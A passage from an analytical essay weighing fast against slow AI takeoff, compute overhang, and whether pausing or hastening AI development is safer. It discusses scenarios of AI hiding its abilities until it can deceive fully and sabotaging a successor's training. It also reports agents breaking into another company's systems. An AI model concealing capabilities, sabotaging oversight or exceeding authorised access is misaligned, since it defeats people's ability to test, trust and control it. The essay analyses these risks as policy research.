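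The comparison is a little unfair, because legislators can move faster in an emergency and the Act covers far more than general-purpose models. But even emergency procedures have fixed steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. A month is quick for a government, but it would be a sixth of a six-month takeoff.

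In a fast takeoff, governments would depend mostly on powers they already had and on rules that take effect automatically. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the dangerous period, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such an agreement would also help in a slow takeoff, where each advance may be too small to convince people that anything serious is happening.

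Ordinary social adaptation is harder to speed up than law. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have about twenty minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only a day to decide.

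Technology might speed up without people speeding up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI could drive a century of progress in under ten years. Even a takeoff that lasted the full ten years, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call slow, would be much too fast for a parliament or a school system to keep up with.

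AI can help to build defences, but a fast takeoff may leave too little time to install them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly at Google DeepMind, considers it likely that cyber-attackers and defenders would both greatly increase their use of AI. With a year between generations of AI, a hospital might repair the weaknesses that one generation had exposed before criminals got the next. With two weeks, it would always be behind, however good the AI's advice was, because people would still have to install the repairs while keeping the hospital running.

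Davidson wants AI companies to have several defences of their own in place before AI greatly accelerates their research. They should be able to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all a thief needs to run the model). They should keep AI systems off the internet and check their work, in case a badly aligned system sabotages the training of its successor. He also wants a respected outside body to approve the most dangerous decisions. All of these protections take time to set up. Davidson proposed that companies commit to pausing if the warning signs appear before the protections are ready.

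The best time for rivals to reach an agreement may be early, when nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources available after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Both could therefore gain by promising now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. A slow takeoff leaves more time for such an agreement because the winner stays uncertain for longer.

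A fast takeoff would also make it harder for AI companies to monitor their rivals. They can roughly estimate how many chips their competitors will have, and so how quickly they are likely to progress, but improvements in software are much harder to see. Davidson worries that a responsible company would speed up merely because it suspected that a less responsible one was about to make a sudden advance. The suspicion might be wrong, and by the time the company found out, it would have alarmed everyone else by speeding up.

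### What people can leave to later AI

One reply is that people should work on making AI safe and leave everything else until later. If superintelligent AI does what people want, it can write the laws, design the defences and work out how to share the wealth, and if it doesn't, having prepared these things in advance won't matter. This argument makes haste more attractive, because an earlier superintelligence would mean earlier help.

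MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the reply for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, someone who spends the next few years searching for drugs without it will help only the patients who would otherwise have waited. They think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology and technology that alters human preferences can also wait, since both will probably come late. But they also think a few people should develop expertise in them now.

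Other problems arise before AI can help solve them. AI may become persuasive enough to damage public debate before it can repair the damage. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. Other people couldn't then use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this danger probably precedes an AI takeover, since AI systems can take over more easily with help from powerful humans.

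Some problems that arise late can be solved only early. The last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years with little change, and governments may negotiate another by about 2027. The new rules could still apply when AI makes the resources of other planets worth fighting over. Presidents and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge during a fast takeoff may already have the job when it starts. Researchers have influence over AI companies because the companies need them, and they will lose most of it when AI can do their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like them to form a "union of concerned computer scientists" before then.

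Preparation can also make AI's help available sooner. In the United States and Britain, civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the best AI available to everyone else. Changing the rules for buying and approving software would let a government use good advice from AI in the months when it needed it most. This wouldn't make more powerful AI arrive any earlier, so it has fewer downsides than hastening the whole field to get early help.

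How much mitigation people can leave to later AI depends partly on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, moderately capable AI is around for years, so institutions can learn to use it before the worst problems arrive. In a fast takeoff, the help and the problems arrive almost together. The AI may give excellent advice within seconds, but a cabinet still needs time to read it, argue about it and decide whether to trust the AI.

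### Whether weaker systems give usable warnings

Much of the advantage of a slow takeoff depends on whether weaker systems reveal the dangers of stronger ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2021, and Scott Alexander summarised their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano starts from a common pattern in technology. If people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. These weaker systems would already have large effects on the world, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening and could experiment on the systems before the situation became deadly.

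Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but he doubts that people will learn much from them. The precursor to the Chicago reactor that achieved the first chain reaction was the same reactor an hour earlier, when it almost could. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, but keeps growing if each is 1.001 times as large. An engineer who looked only at the amount of uranium would see steady progress, while one who looked at the power output would see almost nothing until the end.

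Yudkowsky adds that regulation could hide progress, for instance by keeping self-driving cars off the roads, and that AI systems might hide their abilities. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year.

Yudkowsky's most damaging argument against learning from early releases is that an AI's behaviour may change suddenly even if its ability to deceive improves smoothly. An AI that can conceal 95% of what it intends has good reason to do nothing suspicious, since it would probably get caught. That reason disappears once it can conceal everything. Tests of the weaker version would then have given researchers a lot of reassuring but misleading evidence.

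The two also disagreed about what human evolution suggests about AI. Humans split from the ancestors of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, a short time in the history of animals, and a fairly small change in the brain eventually produced mathematics and spaceships. Alexander calculates, without taking it too seriously, that seven million years corresponds to about one year in the history of AI. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it left easy improvements unused. AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would pick up such improvements early. Alexander was convinced that the comparison shouldn't carry much weight, and the reply does seem strong, at least for abilities that companies know how to test and sell.

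Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what people measure. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that language models had improved steadily at predicting text, while useful abilities had appeared at points nobody could have predicted. Later research partly supports Christiano. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites work showing that some apparent jumps disappear if researchers measure the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. For safety, though, right-or-wrong scoring is sometimes more relevant, because a model that can do all but one of the steps needed to cause harm still can't cause it.

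Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until shortly before the disaster. They eventually found that Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, under an agreed definition of winning. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour because progress was faster than Christiano had expected. But DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold, so anyone watching had a warning.

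Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Alexander. Forecasters on Metaculus gave his version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance after the debate, down about four points from before. These figures are old, and they mainly show that neither side had a decisive argument.

Even a clear warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so warnings can have at least a temporary effect. Anyone relying on warnings needs the response to continue after the embarrassment has passed.

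### How a slow takeoff could turn out worse

A slow takeoff may have no obvious moment to ask whether the next step could cause a disaster, because every new system is only slightly more capable than the last and seems to need only a slightly longer safety check. Scientists had such a moment before the first nuclear test, when they calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before the large particle collider at CERN started, when they checked whether it could destroy the Earth. In a slow takeoff, small risks still add up, and fifty upgrades that each carry a 1% chance of disaster carry about a 40% chance together.

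Experience can also make people less careful. For example, critics might warn that a company's new system, much larger than its predecessor, may already be hiding dangerous abilities. The managers might answer that progress is always gradual and that no earlier system has caused a serious accident of this kind, so the first one will be mild and everybody can learn from it. If they release the system for that reason and are wrong about this particular step, their belief in a slow takeoff will have made the world less safe.

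Several years of takeoff also give dangerous systems time to spread. In a very fast takeoff, it might be enough for one careful project to get everything right once, but in a slow one, every organisation with enough computers has to understand and apply the safety methods, including those that joined late or think the danger is a myth. Even a well-behaved AI wouldn't necessarily prevent others from building a badly behaved one. People might also damage the well-behaved AI by adjusting its goals, and if the first few adjustments went well, it would be hard to resist making more.

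Competition discourages restraint, because once a country's businesses, hospitals and army depend on AI, switching to a less capable system means losing ground to rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some technologies give an advantage to the reckless. For example, only a group that doesn't value its own members' lives can credibly threaten to release a plague, and it can use that threat to extort money and power. The longer such weapons exist without good defences, the more opportunities there are for blackmail.

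The world would keep changing during a slow takeoff, which could make earlier preparations useless. Mass unemployment might bring down the government that had negotiated a treaty on AI, or the company that had made the best safety promises might go bankrupt. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who finds Christiano's smooth takeoff potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's sudden one for similar reasons. Fairly stupid AI systems could kill everyone before superintelligence arrived. Even if people prevented that, they would still need a plan for superintelligence.

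These are good reasons to doubt that a slow takeoff is safe, but weaker reasons to prefer a fast one. A fast takeoff would also have careless managers and competitive pressure, with less time for anybody to object. Extra time does let dangerous systems spread more widely, and this could outweigh the benefits of a slow takeoff if governments and companies used the time badly. Even then, it would support a fast takeoff only if there were also good grounds to trust whoever would control it.

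### Which takeoff the evidence favours

In 2023 Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last, which he measured as the time from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do 100%. Assuming that this happens before 2100, he put about 10% on less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. He warned that the numbers were still changing and not robust, and they are now more useful as a record of his view in 2023 than as a forecast.

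Such numbers depend on whether progress would speed up or run out of ideas once AI improves AI, and Davidson gives a simple model of this in his talk at Anthropic. He imagines one AI that needs three months to write three research papers. The papers make it twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. The next doubling is harder and needs more papers, but two AIs can now write them. If it needs four papers, they finish in two months and progress is speeding up, but if it needs eight, they take four months and progress is slowing down.

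In general, if each doubling needs *r* times as many papers as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long, because twice as many AIs are working on it. So progress speeds up if *r* is below 2 and slows down if *r* is above 2. The table extends the example to ten doublings, which make the AI about a thousand times more efficient.

| Papers needed, compared with the doubling before | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
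|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times as many | 2 months | 9 months |
| 1.9 times | 2.9 months | 24 months |
| 2.1 times | 3.2 months | 38 months |
| 2.67 times | 4 months | 12½ years |

Davidson cites an analysis of image-recognition programs by the research group Epoch, in which each doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the previous one. This puts *r* just below 2. He stresses that the data were noisy and might not apply to AGI. The table suggests that it matters little whether the true value is slightly above or slightly below 2, since 1.9 and 2.1 both give a takeoff of two or three years in this example. A takeoff of a few months needs a value well below 2.

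The model includes only the number of AI researchers. Research also needs large experiments that can take weeks or months, and a thousand extra researchers may just wait longer for the same computers. Davidson considers this the best objection to a very fast takeoff, though not a decisive one. He is less persuaded by the objection that companies have to retrain their models to benefit from new ideas. If better software made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could cut its training time from three months to one and still keep a gain of more than 3,000 times. Many economists he had spoken to expected some kind of bottleneck to matter, and an extreme version of their view limits the acceleration to two or three times, however many AI researchers there are.

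Real-world evidence has improved since then. Sarma and colleagues think the best indicator would be the share of advanced AI research that AI itself does. They sensibly caution that rising automation might only keep progress at its current pace as new ideas become harder to find. Language models drafted most of their review under the direction of human researchers, who checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of the arguments than as evidence.

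Anthropic has published figures of this kind. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is close to one of the two warning signs that Davidson proposed in 2023: three years of software progress, at the rate of 2020 to 2023, in less than eighteen months. (The other was AI that could do a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own.)

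Simple arithmetic predicts the absence of a doubling, so it isn't good evidence for a slow takeoff. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does its share instantly. If AI does 26% of the work, the remaining 74% takes as long as before, and research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It doubles in speed only when AI's share reaches 50%, and becomes ten times as fast at 90%. Davidson's own estimate in 2023 was similar, a speed-up of about 1.3 times when AI had automated 20% of the tasks. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so a company could truthfully report modest effects until quite late.

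METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, provides a more independent measure. It measures software tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But by May 2026 the best systems had reached the limit of the test, and METR said it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

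Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes between three and four doublings, which would take two years at the old rate and ten months at the new one. Both would be fast by the standards of most technologies, but neither is a sudden jump. The measurements support a takeoff that is continuous so far. They can't show what happens next, partly because the test ran out of difficult tasks and partly because research involves more than tidy software tasks.

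Forecasts for the next few years are tentative. Exame (2026) reports in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* that, according to a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, some extrapolations point to AI automating, by mid-2028, research projects that take months. Genewein and colleagues can't rule out that progress will keep accelerating. They estimate that computing power, adjusted for better software, grows about tenfold a year, as hardware becomes 1.5-fold cheaper, investment grows 2.5-fold and software becomes 3-fold better. Ability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to this adjusted computing power, but only linearly if each equal step in ability needs ten times more of it. They expect growth to meet limits eventually, as in every finite system, but say that nobody knows when.

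On balance, the evidence favours a run-up to human-level AI of several years with many intermediate systems, roughly as Christiano predicted. There is much less evidence about the stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence, because the feedback that might make it fast has only begun. Davidson's guess that this stretch will take less than a year remains quite plausible. A government that wants the power to halt a dangerous project during that stretch therefore needs to start legislating well before anyone can tell how long it will last.

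## Whether going faster now would make takeoff slower

If the stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence may last less than a year, lengthening it would be very valuable. In his 2023 footnote, Altman implied that, counterintuitively, hurrying might lengthen it, because a shorter timeline leaves less of a compute overhang.

Suppose governments ban the training of larger AI models for several years. Chip factories keep running and engineers keep improving chip designs, so the computing power a developer could buy grows every month. When the ban ends, a developer can use all those chips at once, and AI jumps to roughly the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers lose the chance to study the several generations of AI that would have come in between. Defenders of haste conclude that developers should use new chips as soon as they can, so that no stock builds up and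 AI advances only as fast as the factories allow.

How bad the jump is depends on how much of the lost progress developers make up. Suppose AI is at level 0 at the start of 2027, gains one level a year and becomes dangerous at level 3. Governments pause its development for three years.

| | AI reaches level 3 | Time it takes to climb from level 0 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2030 | 3 years |
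| Pause, then an instant jump to the old trend | 2030 | None |
| Pause, then progress at double speed | Mid-2031 | 18 months |
| Pause, then progress at the old speed | 2033 | 3 years |

If AI jumps straight back to the old trend, the pause is a mistake, because danger arrives on the same day and nobody has any experience of levels 1 and 2. If progress resumes at the old speed, no time is lost later. If it resumes at double speed, people gain three years at level 0 and lose eighteen months of the climb. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed at the same ratio, with six months gained now and three lost later. Whether the pause is worthwhile at that ratio depends on how much more valuable the later months are.

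### Two meanings of overhang

People use "overhang" to mean either chips that developers could use for AI but don't, or the room for better algorithms on hardware already in use.

Suppose the first human-level AI needs a million chips, and the best possible algorithms would need only ten thousand. None of the million chips is idle, but once AI researchers discover those algorithms, the same chips can run a hundred such AIs.

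Reaching human-level AI early doesn't guarantee a small overhang, whether of unused hardware or of room for better algorithms. A company that gets there early by buying more chips can reduce the stock of unused hardware, but it uses cruder methods, so the AI has more to improve. If the company gets there early because of a clever idea, its methods are better, but the AI needs fewer chips, which leaves plenty of others to run it on.

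Training also takes far more chips than running the finished model. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and could run it on about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies the day training ended. Going faster doesn't remove this gap. The gap probably widens as models grow, because a model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train but only about three times as much to run.

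### The reconstruction of OpenAI's case

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz concede that a long timeline would be safer if the takeoff that followed were equally slow. Their case for a short timeline therefore depends on their argument that a takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if it starts soon.

One of their reasons is that the overhang may be smaller now than it will be later. A new kind of chip or a large increase in spending could suddenly expand the supply of computing power. Governments could also create an overhang by stopping large training runs and then allowing them again. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that it might be good for the leading company to use up the available overhang, even though AGI would then come sooner. This works only if months during takeoff are worth more than months before it, and it works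 best if it brings AGI forward only a little or makes takeoff much longer.

Their other reason is that coordination might be easier sooner than later. In 2023 there were only a few leading AI companies, all of them Western, and most said that they took the risks seriously. Training needed so many chips that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, because profits would attract them, costs would fall, rivals would catch up and employees would leave to start their own. The newcomers might also be less cautious.

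However, most of these changes come from progress in AI, not just from the passing of time. Rivals enter the market when AI becomes profitable, and faster progress makes it profitable sooner. If a company brings AGI forward by two years and the new competitors also arrive two years earlier, coordination is no easier than it would have been.

The premise has also become less plausible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. An agreement among one country's companies would not last long if a rival that close ignored it. Altman and Amodei also both called for a slower pace in 2026, when AI was far more capable, which suggests that developers may become more willing to coordinate as the danger becomes clearer. Hadshar and Lintz allowed in a footnote that future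 companies might be more cautious if awareness of the risks grew dramatically.

### What a pause would leave behind

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would probably cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoffs. Governments would find it much easier to stop large training runs than to stop research on chips, which many other industries need. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics processors doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

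Existing AI would also improve during the pause, since cheaper chips would let it compare more possible answers before choosing one. A government could reduce the jump by lifting the pause gradually, but Belrose doubts that real governments would do this carefully. Even if they did, the amount of computing power developers could legally use would grow faster while the pause was being lifted than it would have without a pause.

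One critic called this a straw man, because the people he agreed with wanted a pause only as a step towards lasting international regulation. Belrose replied that they couldn't assume the regulation would follow. She is right that people should judge a plan partly by what happens if it fails. But this plan could fail in several ways other than a sudden return to unlimited training after ten years.

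For a short pause, her figures give a small overhang. Three years at her rate would make chips only 2.3 times better value. A reader of the online post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reached a much larger number, estimating that developers could train a model about 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- **Better chips.** Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, releases three new generations of graphics cards during the pause. Each is four times better than the last, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.
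- **Better algorithms.** These improve at least as much as the chips, for another factor of 64.
- **Bigger budgets.** Companies double the amount they are willing to spend on one training run every year, for a factor of 8.

Altogether, 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768.

The figure for chips is too high. It comes from comparing Nvidia's RTX 3090 with its successor, the 4090, which Nvidia released two years later, so three generations would take about six years. The fourfold gain was also in running AI models, but the estimate depends on the gain in training them.

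Chips might also improve more slowly during a pause. The post argues that Nvidia plans its research and production around expected demand, which would fall if the largest AI companies stopped training bigger models. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells cards for video games, and that companies would still need chips to run existing AI. The point about existing AI is strong, because a company with millions of paying customers would keep running its data centres even if it couldn't train a successor. A pause would probably slow chip improvement, but not stop it.

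The evidence is mixed on the commenter's further claim that algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace's 2013 study of six areas, including chess, go and physics simulation, where gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. For language models, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year. That compounds to 27-fold over three years, far more than the improvement in chips but well short of 64-fold. Researchers could still test ideas on small models during a pause, but Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *Cruxes for overhang* that some improvements appear, or become worthwhile, only in large models.

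Budgets are the hardest factor to predict. The commenter thought that doubling every year was a conservative estimate, because spending on the largest training runs had been tripling and AI's economic value would become more obvious during the pause. The post instead predicts less investment and fewer people entering the field. Even if companies had the money, they could spend eight times as much the day a pause ends only if chip manufacturers had expanded production during the pause, for customers who weren't yet allowed to use the chips for training.

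The table compares the estimate with ordinary growth and with a pause. During the pause, chips improve at their usual rate, algorithms go through half as many doublings, and budgets stay the same. The last column is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Growth over three years | The comment's estimate | Recent trends without a pause | A pause that slows research and freezes budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
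| Better value from each chip | 64 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| More computing power bought per training run | 8 | 40 | 1 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 27 | 5.2 |
| Total | 32,768 | About 2,500 | About 12 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power in large training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, the rate used in the middle column. Adding improvements that developers make after the main training raises the total to more than 30-fold a year, or at least 27,000-fold over three years. The comment's figure is close to what three years of uninterrupted progress would bring, which implies that a three-year pause would barely slow AI progress.

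The jump in the last column is about as large as one ordinary year of growth in chips, budgets and algorithms, so it poses a very different problem from a 32,000-fold jump. It might still be dangerous if it came in a week, and it would be larger if companies had kept buying chips to serve customers and then switched them to training.

None of these totals measures how much more capable AI would become. By the same paper's figures, GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computing power in training as GPT-2, and better algorithms made each unit about 80 times as effective. Together, these increased effective computing power 800,000-fold, or nearly 20 doublings. Measured in doublings, a 32,000-fold jump would be about three-quarters as large as that increase, and a twelvefold jump less than a fifth as large.

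### Weighing the jump against the delay

The main effect of a pause is that AI arrives later. An overhang is a side effect that cancels some of the delay. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* grants that side effects are sometimes larger than main effects, but argues that people shouldn't expect this before looking at the details.

Anyone arguing that a pause does more harm than good has to know roughly where the danger begins, since a jump in capabilities after the pause may do little damage if it stops well short of that point. They also have to show that AI would recover nearly all the lost ground almost at once, and that lessons from the intermediate systems would have applied to the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubts this last claim, because an AI that can deceive people may behave quite differently from its predecessors. Anyone who shares his doubt has less reason to worry about missing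 the intermediate systems.

A pause also gives people more time if AI would otherwise have become dangerous before the pause ended. If AI would have become dangerous in two years, a five-year pause adds at least three years, whatever happens when it ends.

How quickly developers catch up after a pause also matters. If takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, and developers need eighteen months to use up the overhang, safety researchers lose only six months of takeoff. Developers can't necessarily train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends, because they learn from each increase in size. In Stein-Perlman's example, a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a developer who had completed one a tenth as large a year earlier. A pause would also cut the revenue from better models, which normally pays for more chips and attracts talented researchers.

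The post is less convincing when it treats the chip shortage of 2023 as very strong evidence against a jump. A reader objected that a shortage ought to make a jump more likely, and he seems to be right. If developers are short of chips, chips are limiting their progress, and that is when extra chips would help most. The shortage does suggest that factories can't expand quickly, but they would have the whole pause to expand.

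Stein-Perlman concludes that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if AI can largely catch up after the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. A sudden end is quite possible, since a law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might abandon it after a rival's unexpected success, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik. A limit that rises a little every year would carry less risk than one that disappears on a fixed date. Governments could also make computing power more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, and neither would leave a stock of cheap chips for developers to use later. Although the threat of an overhang is a good reason to plan the end of a pause carefully, it is a weak reason to oppose slowing down in general.

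### The search for overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a technology whose progress stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while some important input kept improving, and which then caught up quickly. He went through a database of 135 technologies and another 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all.

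The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when war diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. Few people spent much money on fast cars, so the gap might have closed much earlier in a more important field.

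Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better on a graph, with a pause followed by a complete recovery. But the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at once, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a ban.

Heninger suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won them still have influence when the bans are due to end, and the banned industry has less money to fight back. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed the next year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Investors and students also take a ban as a sign that a field has poor prospects, and the students may not return. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for one of its inputs, that input also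 improves more slowly.

He also notes that people don't expect overhangs elsewhere. Building nuclear power stations became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall at once to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

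A reader of the article replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power. An AI developer can often get a better model by using the same method with more chips, but a nuclear engineer can't make a reactor ten times better by buying ten times as much steel.

Another reader, in the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. It limited the great powers' fleets until the mid-1930s while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's weighted count, American aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it but found no data on naval tonnage that he trusted to within a factor of two. He also thought the size of a navy depended mainly on the international situation, and a naval historian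 in the discussion agreed that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan.

The search is evidence against the view that a jump is inevitable. But few technologies have been stopped by outside restrictions and then fully released, so an overhang had few chances to appear. It is also hard to find another technology that improves as predictably as AI does with the quantity of a single input. The historical record lowers the probability of a large jump in AI but doesn't come close to ruling it out.

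### The conflict with building more chips

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the production of AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this contradicted the case for haste that Altman had made a year earlier. If unused computing power makes takeoff dangerous, a company worried about that danger shouldn't try to vastly increase the supply of chips. Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment.

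Some readers defended the plan. One argued that companies would use new AI chips immediately, so progress would be fast but continuous, and developers would discover safety problems before they had enough hardware for superintelligence. He compared idle chips to explosives, which are dangerous because they release their energy all at once.

Another reader answered with two thought experiments. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, extremely powerful AI would exist tomorrow, so hastening everything can't make takeoff slower. And if everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on as before, takeoff would be just as fast as if they had never slept, so delaying everything doesn't make it faster. The speed of takeoff depends on whether one necessary ingredient falls behind the others and holds them back. In the overhang argument, that ingredient is chips.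 People who believe the argument can hasten algorithms and the use of existing chips, but they should want new chips to arrive as slowly as possible.

This answer seems right. Using new chips immediately keeps them from lying idle, but it also brings human-level AI closer, and the larger stock of chips is still there when AI discovers better algorithms. The defence of going faster works only for someone confident that developers will find the problems in time, and that person already had little reason to fear an overhang.

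Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reject the argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to invent algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster AIs. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. On this view, takeoff could be fast even if there were no idle chips beforehand.

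Whether there is a threshold is uncertain, and Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at science counts against one of the main reasons to expect one. But the electricity comparison doesn't depend on a threshold. It suggests that there is enormous room for better algorithms and hardware, and filling today's data centres doesn't reduce that room.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call Altman's argument an excuse and say his chip plans showed it was insincere. That is a reason to distrust Altman's word, but the argument could still be correct. Even if it is, a company that adds to the supply of chips can't use it to justify its own haste.

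### What the data-centre boom implies

By 2026 AI companies were short of chips. Several leading companies told Albergotti that they feared they had spent too little on computing power (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026). Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough electricity, chips or data-centre space. Steve Newman described this change from surplus to shortage in the title of his article, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

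The shortage exists even though, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are each investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. The shortage weakens the case for hurrying. With no stock of idle chips to use up, companies can go faster with hardware mainly by building more of it, which enlarges the supply available for any later breakthrough.

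The boom also affects what a pause would do, because construction takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion data centre, which the company expects to take four or five years to build. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If governments paused AI training tomorrow, companies would still receive many of the chips and buildings they had already ordered. Belrose would be largely right for the first two or three years, and available computing power would keep growing. In a longer pause, companies would have time to cancel orders, and rebuilding the supply afterwards would take years.

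Very short pauses, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, hardly matter in this respect. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 17% in six weeks. In Gan's model, this growth is even useful, because a developer who starts late can follow the same path with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety research.

Governments that fear an overhang could limit the supply of chips as well as their use in training. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post thought limits on chip factories would be easier to coordinate than limits on software, because the factories depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few participants could slow everyone down. Limiting supply would keep the stock of hardware small and, unlike haste, give people more time before AGI. A limit on all chips would be expensive and unpopular, since hospitals,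 carmakers and phone companies need them too, so a workable limit would have to apply only to the most advanced AI chips.

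## Whether time for safety work is worth more later

Hastening AI to avoid an overhang gives up early months for safety work to gain late ones, while a pause that leaves an overhang does the reverse. If haste loses *a* early months and gains *b* late ones, it is worthwhile only if a late month reduces the risk of catastrophe more than *a*/*b* times as much as an early month does.

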